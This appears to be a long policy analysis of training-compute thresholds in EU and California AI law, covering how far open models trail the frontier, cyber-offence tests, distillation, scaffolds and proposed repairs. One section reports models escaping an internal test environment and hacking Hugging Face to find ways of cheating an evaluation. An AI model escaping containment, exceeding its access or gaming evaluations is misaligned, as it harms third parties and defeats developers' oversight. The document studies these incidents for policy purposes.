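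The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. V4 Pro was level with models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on those CAISI chose. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably closer to what users would find on new work.

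An open-weight model isn't necessarily small or below a compute threshold. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which makes it larger than the original GPT-4, according to figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It may well exceed the European threshold, in which case models below the threshold lag further behind the frontier than open models do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

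### How the gap depends on the task

The gap is smallest on short tasks whose answers are easy to check. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, and Gemma passed every task that needed one tool call. Tests like these also understate differences between models, because two models that both score near 100% may perform very differently on harder problems.

Much of an agent's work is short and repetitive, so some researchers want small models to do most of it. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running language models, cites estimates by Belcak and colleagues that a small model could take over 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks, and that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by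 default and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

An agent that sends 60% of its calls to a small model and the rest to a frontier model still depends on the frontier model, whose developer has the full duties. Someone who wants to use only models below the compute threshold has to handle the hard 40% of calls with them too.

On knowledge-heavy questions, V4 Pro was five or six points behind GPT-5.5. Its design helps explain why the gap wasn't larger. According to Kimchi, a software vendor, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them per token. The full set can store many facts, while the training compute depends on the 49 billion. A model like Gemma can store far fewer facts and relies more on retrieval.

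The gap widens on long or unfamiliar work. V4 Pro was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and 33 behind on ARC-AGI-2. Both use test material that CAISI or ARC Prize keeps private, so the models had less chance to learn it in advance. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, reports that they are strong on many benchmarks but far behind on a few unusual ones, and that in daily use people have to restart an agent with a fresh context more often.

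GPT-5 and Gemma also failed on long plans in different ways. GPT-5 mostly stopped early, sometimes after making a plan it never carried out. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and tried to use tools that didn't exist in another 36%. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a longer step limit would only let Gemma invent more tools. GPT-5 passed only a tenth of these runs, and the level has five tasks, so these results are weak evidence about how large the frontier's lead is.

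### Cyber offence

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model with an estimate below the European threshold, came closer to the frontier on narrow tasks than on a long one. On 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was released. This fits the wider pattern of small gaps on short tasks and large gaps on long ones, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such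 tests.

V4 Pro was much cheaper, however. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make 44 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only on tasks that V4 Pro has some chance of solving, but on those they can be enough for it to succeed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best models. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated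 failures had no consequences. On a well-guarded network, the first few failures might expose the attacker.

Later open models have stayed about the same distance behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open model released in October matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open models have improved at cyber tasks.

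### The best system or any dangerous system

Whether a steady gap is reassuring or alarming depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose models below the threshold always stay eight months behind the frontier. If frontier models become able to carry out some dangerous attack, models below the threshold will be able to do it eight months later. The lag is the same before and after that point, so a regulator who tracks only the lag would not see that anything had changed.

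A system's danger can be judged relative to the best system available or by what it can do in absolute terms. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is relative, and by that standard it is reasonable to leave out a model eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5's estimated training compute is well above the European threshold, and eight months later V4 Pro offered similar performance with an estimate just below it. That capability was still as useful to someone who wanted to misuse it, even though it was no longer at the frontier.

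*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) supports judging the risk of cyberattacks by what a model can do rather than by how far it trails the frontier. It reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with open models, but independent tests also show dangerous cyber skills spreading. For some harms, much less capability is enough, however good frontier models become. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as seven billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models.

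Supporters of a relative standard can reply that a given capability becomes less dangerous over time. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. An exploit that would have worked in April may fail in December because someone has fixed the software. The argument is good when applied to cyber offence, provided defenders use the months they gain. It is much weaker for fraud and political persuasion, because no equivalent fix exists for the people targeted.

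Lawmakers have to decide whether a threshold needs to catch only the best system or every system above a fixed level of danger. If the aim is early warning of new capabilities, catching the best system is enough, and a lag of several months between the frontier and smaller models with these aids suggests that a compute threshold can still do this. If every system that can do serious harm should carry the same duties, the threshold will start to miss some of them once that lag has passed.

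## Capable models below the line, and whether anyone intends it

A compute threshold can give early warning of new dangers only while the most capable models are above it. By the end of 2026, some frontier models were below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less compute than this, including some that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". It is much less clear whether any developer keeps its models below a threshold on purpose.

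### What Anthropic disclosed

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, some Claude models were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, and he credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI companies' training runs, was one of the outsiders who guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Nesov now writes that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that threshold.

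McCandlish didn't name the models or give a total for any of them. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 for Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* gives 1.3 × 10^27, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed. Both figures estimate what Anthropic could have used, and they may be too high for Mythos, since similar guesses were apparently too high for Opus.

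The accounting method is also unclear. According to the same thread, McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. That leaves open whether it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the European Commission counts, and how it treats models that start from an older model's weights. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later continued training it with another 3 × 10^25 might count only the new training, but under California's clause the total would be 1.1 × 10^26.

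The disclosure matters mostly for California and the states that copied its threshold. McCandlish expects Anthropic's proposed lower threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them are already above the EU's threshold but below California's.

On the same day, Anthropic also published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is about pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Some readers mistook it for the source of the compute figure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The later versions therefore seem to have improved mainly through training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total, but it lets a developer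 improve a model without a larger pretraining run.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had already released a frontier model, GPT-5, that was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about a third below the Californian threshold but well above the European one. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

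Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pretraining run, but by 2025 a developer could gain more by using reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model to reason. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more training tasks, experiments and time, while competitors were releasing new models. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again once OpenAI had more chips.

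Figures for earlier OpenAI models, from the same Japanese summary, are consistent with this explanation.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, were more capable.

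A smaller model also costs less to run. At launch, OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5. Prices are only a rough guide to cost because they include profit margins, but a fifteenfold difference would matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Avoiding regulation is a much weaker explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, and President Trump had already revoked the federal order with the same threshold. The company could have been preparing for bills that hadn't yet passed, but GPT-5 was several times above the European threshold, which was already law.

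### Why California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law.

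Accounts differ on why the law didn't cover the incident. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which suggests that the problem was the models' stage of development. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, which most naturally refers to how serious an incident has to be.

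The text of the act supports the state's explanation. A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the act limits to four situations:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
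- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Public accounts of the break-in mention no deaths or injuries and no damage on that scale, so the first three situations don't fit.

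The last comes closer, because the models got around OpenAI's controls. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But the state would also have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator could have argued that it did, since the models had broken into another company's systems without human direction, but the state evidently took the narrower view.

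OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report on the models because it hadn't deployed them, but the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers development and use as well as deployment. A model in the middle of a training run might not yet have passed 10^26 operations, but the reason for excluding it would then be the compute threshold rather than its stage of development.

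The compute explanation is hard to check because laboratories usually keep their training totals secret. If both models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the incident duty didn't apply to them. But McCandlish also says Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, which makes this explanation of an incident at OpenAI less convincing.

Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, helps separate the explanations. Its author, Scott Wiener, now says Newsom should have signed it. The bill had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost, so it would not have covered a model below that threshold either. But its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting autonomously in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener's criticism makes sense if the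 definition of an incident was the obstacle, but not if the models were below the compute threshold.

California has since focused on incidents and oversight. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) describes AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. The attorney general also has powers outside Senate Bill 53 and subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News, 2026).

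The narrow definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported explanation, and it would have been enough on its own. Even if OpenAI had trained both models with 10^27 operations, it would have had to report the break-in only if the deception clause applied. The incident is thus weak evidence that compute thresholds miss dangerous models, although a lower threshold might also have been necessary if the two models were below 10^26.

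### What evidence of avoidance would look like

If developers were cutting training runs short to avoid a threshold, there would be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern around tax thresholds. The table shows how far some of the models discussed earlier were from the nearest threshold above them.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Distance below the next threshold |
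|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 65% below the European threshold |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 51% below the European threshold |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 42% below the European threshold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3% below the European threshold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 34% below the Californian threshold |

Only V4 Pro is close enough to the European threshold to look suspicious. It has 49 billion active weights, so under the 6ND formula the estimate implies about 33 trillion training tokens. Roughly a trillion more would have put it over the threshold.

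But if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25. V4 Pro may already be above the threshold, especially since the European count also includes reinforcement learning attempts and private synthetic data. DeepSeek also has a limited supply of chips, which could explain a run of this size even if European law played no part. The estimates are also too few and too uncertain for a proper statistical test.

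McCandlish's disclosure is evidence against bunching at Anthropic. A company trying to stay below California's threshold would want to use almost as much compute as the threshold allows. Some Claude models apparently used far less, which fits better with choosing a model size for cost or speed.

Internal documents, such as a memo citing the law as the reason for a compute budget, would be much stronger evidence of intent than training totals. No such document has become public. California's subpoena to OpenAI could turn up planning records, but the state issued it to investigate the escapes.

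Investigators could also look for product changes timed to a law. A developer might shrink a planned training run soon after a threshold becomes law, or start selling a model and its scaffold through separate companies just before the duties take effect. Nothing public shows that a developer has done either. Moonshot may even have done the opposite. About two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, it followed K2.5 with the much larger Kimi K3, which may well exceed the European threshold.

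Efficiency can explain the known cases without any intent to avoid the law. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods developed since then are worth a threefold increase in compute. An equally capable model would now take about 10^26 FLOP, so any further gain in efficiency would bring it below California's threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

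The lack of evidence for avoidance is only mildly reassuring, because regulators can't compare a developer's original plan with what it did, and outsiders can't verify most training totals. California's yearly review of its definitions has to consider whether people other than the developer can check who is covered, which they currently can't do for most closed models.

### What a developer would save by staying below

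Staying below a threshold makes commercial sense only if complying would cost a developer more than the lost capability is worth. Reliable public figures for compliance costs are scarce. The paperwork under California's act is probably inexpensive for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, because the act requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe particular standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that reporting could become an administrative formality. The EU's duties are broader and probably cost more.

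OpenAI's account of its new safeguards for training and testing gives some indication of how burdensome stricter rules might be. The company says the safeguards took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of compute, and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI adopted them after its own security failures, so they don't show how burdensome it is to comply with Senate Bill 53. But if a future law required similar measures above a compute threshold, developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below it.

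A smaller model can save a company a lot of money even without a legal threshold. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the compute for the earlier 300-call agent task costs about 42 cents. A company running a million such tasks a day would spend about $153 million a year, and halving the number of active weights would save roughly $77 million. The real saving could be higher, because inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training. By comparison, compliance would cost $10 million a year if it took 20 employees at $500,000 each, which is an invented staffing figure.

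Smaller models also answer faster and need fewer chips. A company with a fixed supply can use the freed chips to serve more customers or run more experiments. These benefits don't depend on compute thresholds, so a developer that chose a small model for legal reasons might have chosen the same one anyway.

The calculation is different for a planned run that would only just cross a threshold. A developer that cut a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations would lose almost no capability and save about $7.7 million in compute. Even a modest compliance cost could affect the decision. Outsiders would also find such a small cut almost impossible to detect.

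Large companies gain less from keeping a model below a threshold, because another model may already bring them under the law. If Mythos used more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California regardless of how much compute its other models used. Because its yearly revenue is above $500 million, it also has to publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. If it kept another model below the threshold, it would not have to publish a transparency report for that model, but large laboratories usually publish a similar document with major releases anyway.

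Those company-wide duties close only part of the gap, because Anthropic could publish a safety framework and still have no duty to report an incident involving one of its smaller Claude models.

A company whose largest model is just below the threshold has the most to gain from staying there, because it avoids the company-wide duties as well. DeepSeek might be in this position in Europe, depending on how much compute V4 Pro's training actually used. But European duties apply to individual models, so a larger company could also reduce its obligations there by keeping one model below 10^25 FLOP.

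### Whether large laboratories want to burden their rivals

Some critics suspect large laboratories of doing the opposite and supporting wider rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI faced this suspicion in August 2026 when it asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites technology executive Darren Kimura, who said large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb the extra costs, while their competitors may not. The request could also improve OpenAI's reputation with regulators and investors after the break-in.

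OpenAI answers that it wants to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Both motives could be real. Its own models had just shown why internal testing needs better security, and a competitor that had to adopt the same safeguards would also face the delays OpenAI was complaining about. But as long as the rules apply only above 10^26 operations, they would affect only competitors that can pay for very large training runs, and most start-ups would be exempt.

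A lower compute threshold would affect more companies. McCandlish responds to the suspicion by saying that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors and, if so, more of its capable models would be newly covered. Outsiders can't check this without compute totals for individual models.

Even if McCandlish is right about the number of models, Anthropic's extra costs could be smaller than a rival's. Suppose a company pays $5 million a year for safety staff and general procedures, plus $1 million for each covered model. If Anthropic already has one covered model, adding four more raises its costs by $4 million. A rival with only one model between 10^25 and 10^26 would go from paying nothing to paying $6 million. These figures are invented, but the rival's costs would still rise more whenever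 company-wide costs far exceed the cost of each additional model.

Anthropic's proposal would apply only to large developers, which would protect many start-ups but not every competitor. Anthropic also disclosed training totals, which McCandlish acknowledges are useful to rivals. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to publicise that most of its models were below the threshold.

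## Proposed repairs and how each fares against substitution

Companies, researchers and lawmakers have suggested several repairs, including Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold. Each has to account for developers' ability to move capability out of the counted training run and into inference, retrieval, a scaffold or a distilled student. A repair that does this may still make a bad law if developers can't tell whether it applies to them, or if it covers thousands of harmless projects.

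California's Senate Bill 53 contains a reasonable test of certainty. When the California Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment if the act will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The current threshold of 10^26 operations is simple, and developers can apply it in advance, but outsiders usually can't verify the total.

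### A lower threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that large developers' duties begin at 10^25 operations. This would cut California's threshold tenfold, to the figure the EU already uses. GPT-5 would probably be above it, along with some of the Claude models that are now exempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro, on Epoch AI's estimate, would still be just below it, and so would the example model.

A lower threshold doesn't change how much a developer gains from substitutes, but it reduces the performance the developer can reach without owing any duties. Suppose the substitutes are together worth a tenfold increase in training compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model just below it can match one trained with 10^27 FLOP and no substitutes. With a threshold of 10^25, it can match one trained with 10^26, which is where California's legislators meant the duties to begin. The lower threshold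 therefore works as a safety margin, much like the tenfold one that Heim and Koessler recommended, whichever substitute the developer uses.

Better algorithms would use up that margin in about 15 to 25 months at the rates discussed earlier. To keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, lawmakers would have to keep cutting it. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. A run that size costs about $200,000 at the prices used earlier, so the law would soon cover university projects.

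According to the projection cited earlier, even a single cut to the threshold would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. Anthropic proposes to address this by limiting the duties to large developers, which in California currently means companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but a company with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would still be exempt after the cut.

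A lower threshold could also make avoidance more tempting. The $10 million compliance bill imagined earlier is a seventh of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, but more than the cost of a run of 10^25. The revenue test reduces this problem, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford the bill and may well have other models above the threshold.

California's legislators have already rejected one version of this repair. According to the California State Assembly analysis, Senate Bill 53 once covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, but its sponsors removed them to address opponents' concerns. Opponents could argue at the time that such models were well behind the frontier, but that is much harder to argue now that Anthropic has disclosed how many of its own models are below 10^26.

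### Counting more of the computation

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would directly address distillation. If the example model learnt from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to 5.9 × 10^25, far above the European threshold. A company would then gain nothing by training a large teacher in secret and selling only the student.

This wrongly treats every student as the equal of its teacher. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student scored 34% on a science test where guessing gives 25%. A student that weak would count as a frontier model in California if its teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. New York's repealed distillation clause avoided some of these cases by exempting students that cost less than $5 million to train.

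A regulator could instead count a share of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Suppose the teacher generates 45 trillion tokens over its lifetime, and 1.5 trillion of them go into the student's training data. The student's share is one-thirtieth of the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^24, which brings its total to about 1.07 × 10^25. But that total would shrink as other people used the teacher more, so the student's developer couldn't know it before training. If the teacher belonged to a rival, the developer wouldn't know the teacher's training compute either.

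Other cases are harder still. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several:

- A training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version. The law could count the repeated work once or twice.
- A model keeps learning after release. Counting everything it does as training would bring nearly all its inference into the total.
- A developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better model design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. The new model could inherit the old one's status, and so could any model designed with the new one's help.

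Dean Ball, whose earlier criticism of compute thresholds appears above, and his co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer each question. They worry that the answers would be intricate and differ between states, so that the same model might be a frontier model in one state and not in another. They also expect some companies to exploit the details to stay just below a threshold, and regulators to respond with audits of training records that cost both sides a lot and add little safety.

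These are good reasons not to count every operation that contributed to a model, but weaker reasons to ignore teacher models altogether, since a company that distils its own model has all the necessary records. A narrow rule covering teachers and students within the same company would stop the hidden-teacher plan without requiring anyone to estimate a rival's compute.

Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, which would account for inference compute without measuring it. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference is worth a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, in training compute. The European threshold might therefore fall to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for models that normally use ten times as much inference as a plain model, and to 4 × 10^23 for those that use a hundred times as much. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and V4 Pro are all above 2 × 10^24, so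 even the higher threshold would cover most of the capable models now below the European line.

A lower threshold for models that reason at length might soon cover nearly every new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that essentially every frontier company adopted the reasoning method after OpenAI released o1. If almost all new models reason at length, the lower threshold becomes the ordinary one and has the same drawbacks as any other cut to the threshold. A developer might also argue that the lower threshold doesn't apply to a model trained on short attempts, even if users can make it reason ten times longer after release.

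No form of wider counting does much to address retrieval or scaffolds. The retrieval store in the earlier example took 2 × 10^20 FLOP to build, so adding all of it to the example model's total would raise that total by about 0.002%.

### Thresholds on inference

A law could also set a threshold on inference itself, either for everything a model does or for a single task.

A threshold on total inference would mostly measure popularity. If customers ran a million of the 300-call agent tasks each day, the example model would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. A popular homework helper would pass that threshold too. An attacker who ran a thousand agent tasks would use only 6 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to notice in the total.

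A compute threshold for each task would track the danger more closely. An attempt of 50 million tokens, the budget in some of the cybersecurity tests described earlier, takes the example model about 10^19 FLOP. A law could require the company running the model to review any task that large. But a scaffold keeps its notes in files, so a user can stop at 40 million tokens and start a new session from the notes. A user could also switch to a smaller model. One with 30 billion active weights can process 167 million tokens with the same 10^19 FLOP.

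Better scaffolds can even reduce the amount of inference a system uses. In ARC Prize's tests, the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score also cut its token use by 49% on the games both setups solved. Under a threshold on inference, the more capable system would have counted as the smaller risk.

Enforcement depends on someone being able to see the computation. A training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP occupies 5,000 H100 chips for six weeks. A single H100 at half its peak speed can perform 10^19 FLOP in less than six hours, although generating text usually uses chips less efficiently. Many people can rent or buy this much computing power and use it without anyone else knowing what for.

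In the most detailed study of what regulators could do, Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what a provider reports, and enforcing limits. The ratings range from technology in commercial use to ideas with no working version. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial basis.

The ratings make inference rules sound readier than they are. A top rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that the technology would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

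Ansari then considers who might try to defeat each mechanism: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it, each at three levels of skill. The favourable ratings hold only when the deploying company cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. A user can spread requests across many accounts. A deploying company can lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards built into its weights, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. Ansari rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state.

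Cloud companies are the obvious candidates for such duties because many of them host both training and inference. Ansari discusses proposals for them to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Verification is easier for training, where a few large customers book chips for weeks, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring inference also raises more serious privacy problems, because a record of someone's requests reveals far more than a record of a training run. California would also need to widen its law, Senate Bill 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that this law and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed Senate Bill 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors.

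Rules for hosted inference might still be worthwhile without a FLOP threshold. A hosting company could look for heavy use that resembles a cyberattack and check who the customer is. Those rules would miss people who run downloaded models on their own hardware, and several of the most capable models below the European threshold are available to download. Ansari recommends keeping training thresholds as an early filter.

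### Testing the model with its scaffold attached

A regulator could test what the system can do instead of relying on compute. Long reasoning, retrieval, tools and distilled skills all raise the score if the tester includes them, so this repair can in principle account for every substitute, provided the test is good enough.

Under-elicitation means that a test fails to bring out everything a system can do. The ARC-AGI-3 and cybersecurity results described earlier show how much a tester can miss with the wrong harness or too small a token budget.

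Testers can also simply make too few attempts. Suppose a system completes a dangerous task 5% of the time. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

For the price of one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 44 with V4 Pro, which would give a 90% chance of at least one success. After ten failures in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. At $100 per attempt, near the top of the range AISI reports, this costs $30,000 for one task and $2.1 million for 70 tasks. That would be a small expense for a frontier laboratory but a large one for a company whose training run cost $6 million.

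Another problem is that a test covers only the scaffolds that exist at the time. If someone builds a better one six months later, a company can retest and restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testers can reduce the risk by using the best available scaffold, allowing more tokens than ordinary users would pay for, and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

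Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose using dangerous capabilities as the legal trigger for different reasons. Experts don't agree on which properties matter or how to measure them, and a dangerous property may emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. They also think much of the value of AI regulation lies in gathering evidence before anyone is sure which capabilities are dangerous. A law that applied only after a model failed a test would produce that evidence too late.

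This is a good objection to a test used alone. Such a test also fails California's standard of early determination, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A law could avoid both problems by requiring tests above a low compute threshold and reserving the expensive duties for systems that do well on dangerous tasks. The low threshold would still miss some small models in good scaffolds, but a developer would lose much more capability by staying below 10^24 FLOP than by staying below 10^25.

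Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California recently passed two laws on the auditors who could do this testing, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, with the approval criteria due by May 2027. Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. The scaffolds and token budgets these auditors use will matter as much as their independence, because an independent auditor with a poor scaffold could unknowingly approve a dangerous system.

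### Designation by a regulator

The EU already has a repair for models below its compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of weights, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact.

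These criteria let the Commission consider almost everything a substitute adds. It could count a distilled model's test scores, or look at what a model does with a search engine and a code interpreter. Unlike a compute threshold, designation under these criteria doesn't depend on where the capability came from.

It does depend on how the capability compares with the frontier. The Commission has to find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines relative to the most advanced models. V4 Pro performed about as well as an eight-month-old frontier model, so DeepSeek could argue that it doesn't qualify. A developer whose models always stayed eight months behind could make the same argument every time, even as each model became more dangerous than the last. The Commission could reply that a widely used model has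 an equivalent impact without matching the best test scores. That argument would work better for a popular agent than for a model that only a few attackers had downloaded.

Designation is also slow compared with how fast models change. Officials have to notice a model, gather evidence, hear the provider's objections and defend the decision if the provider goes to court. By then the provider may have replaced the model. Developers also lose certainty, because they can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models. A developer might acquire duties because an unrelated company built an excellent scaffold for the developer's model, while that company acquired none.

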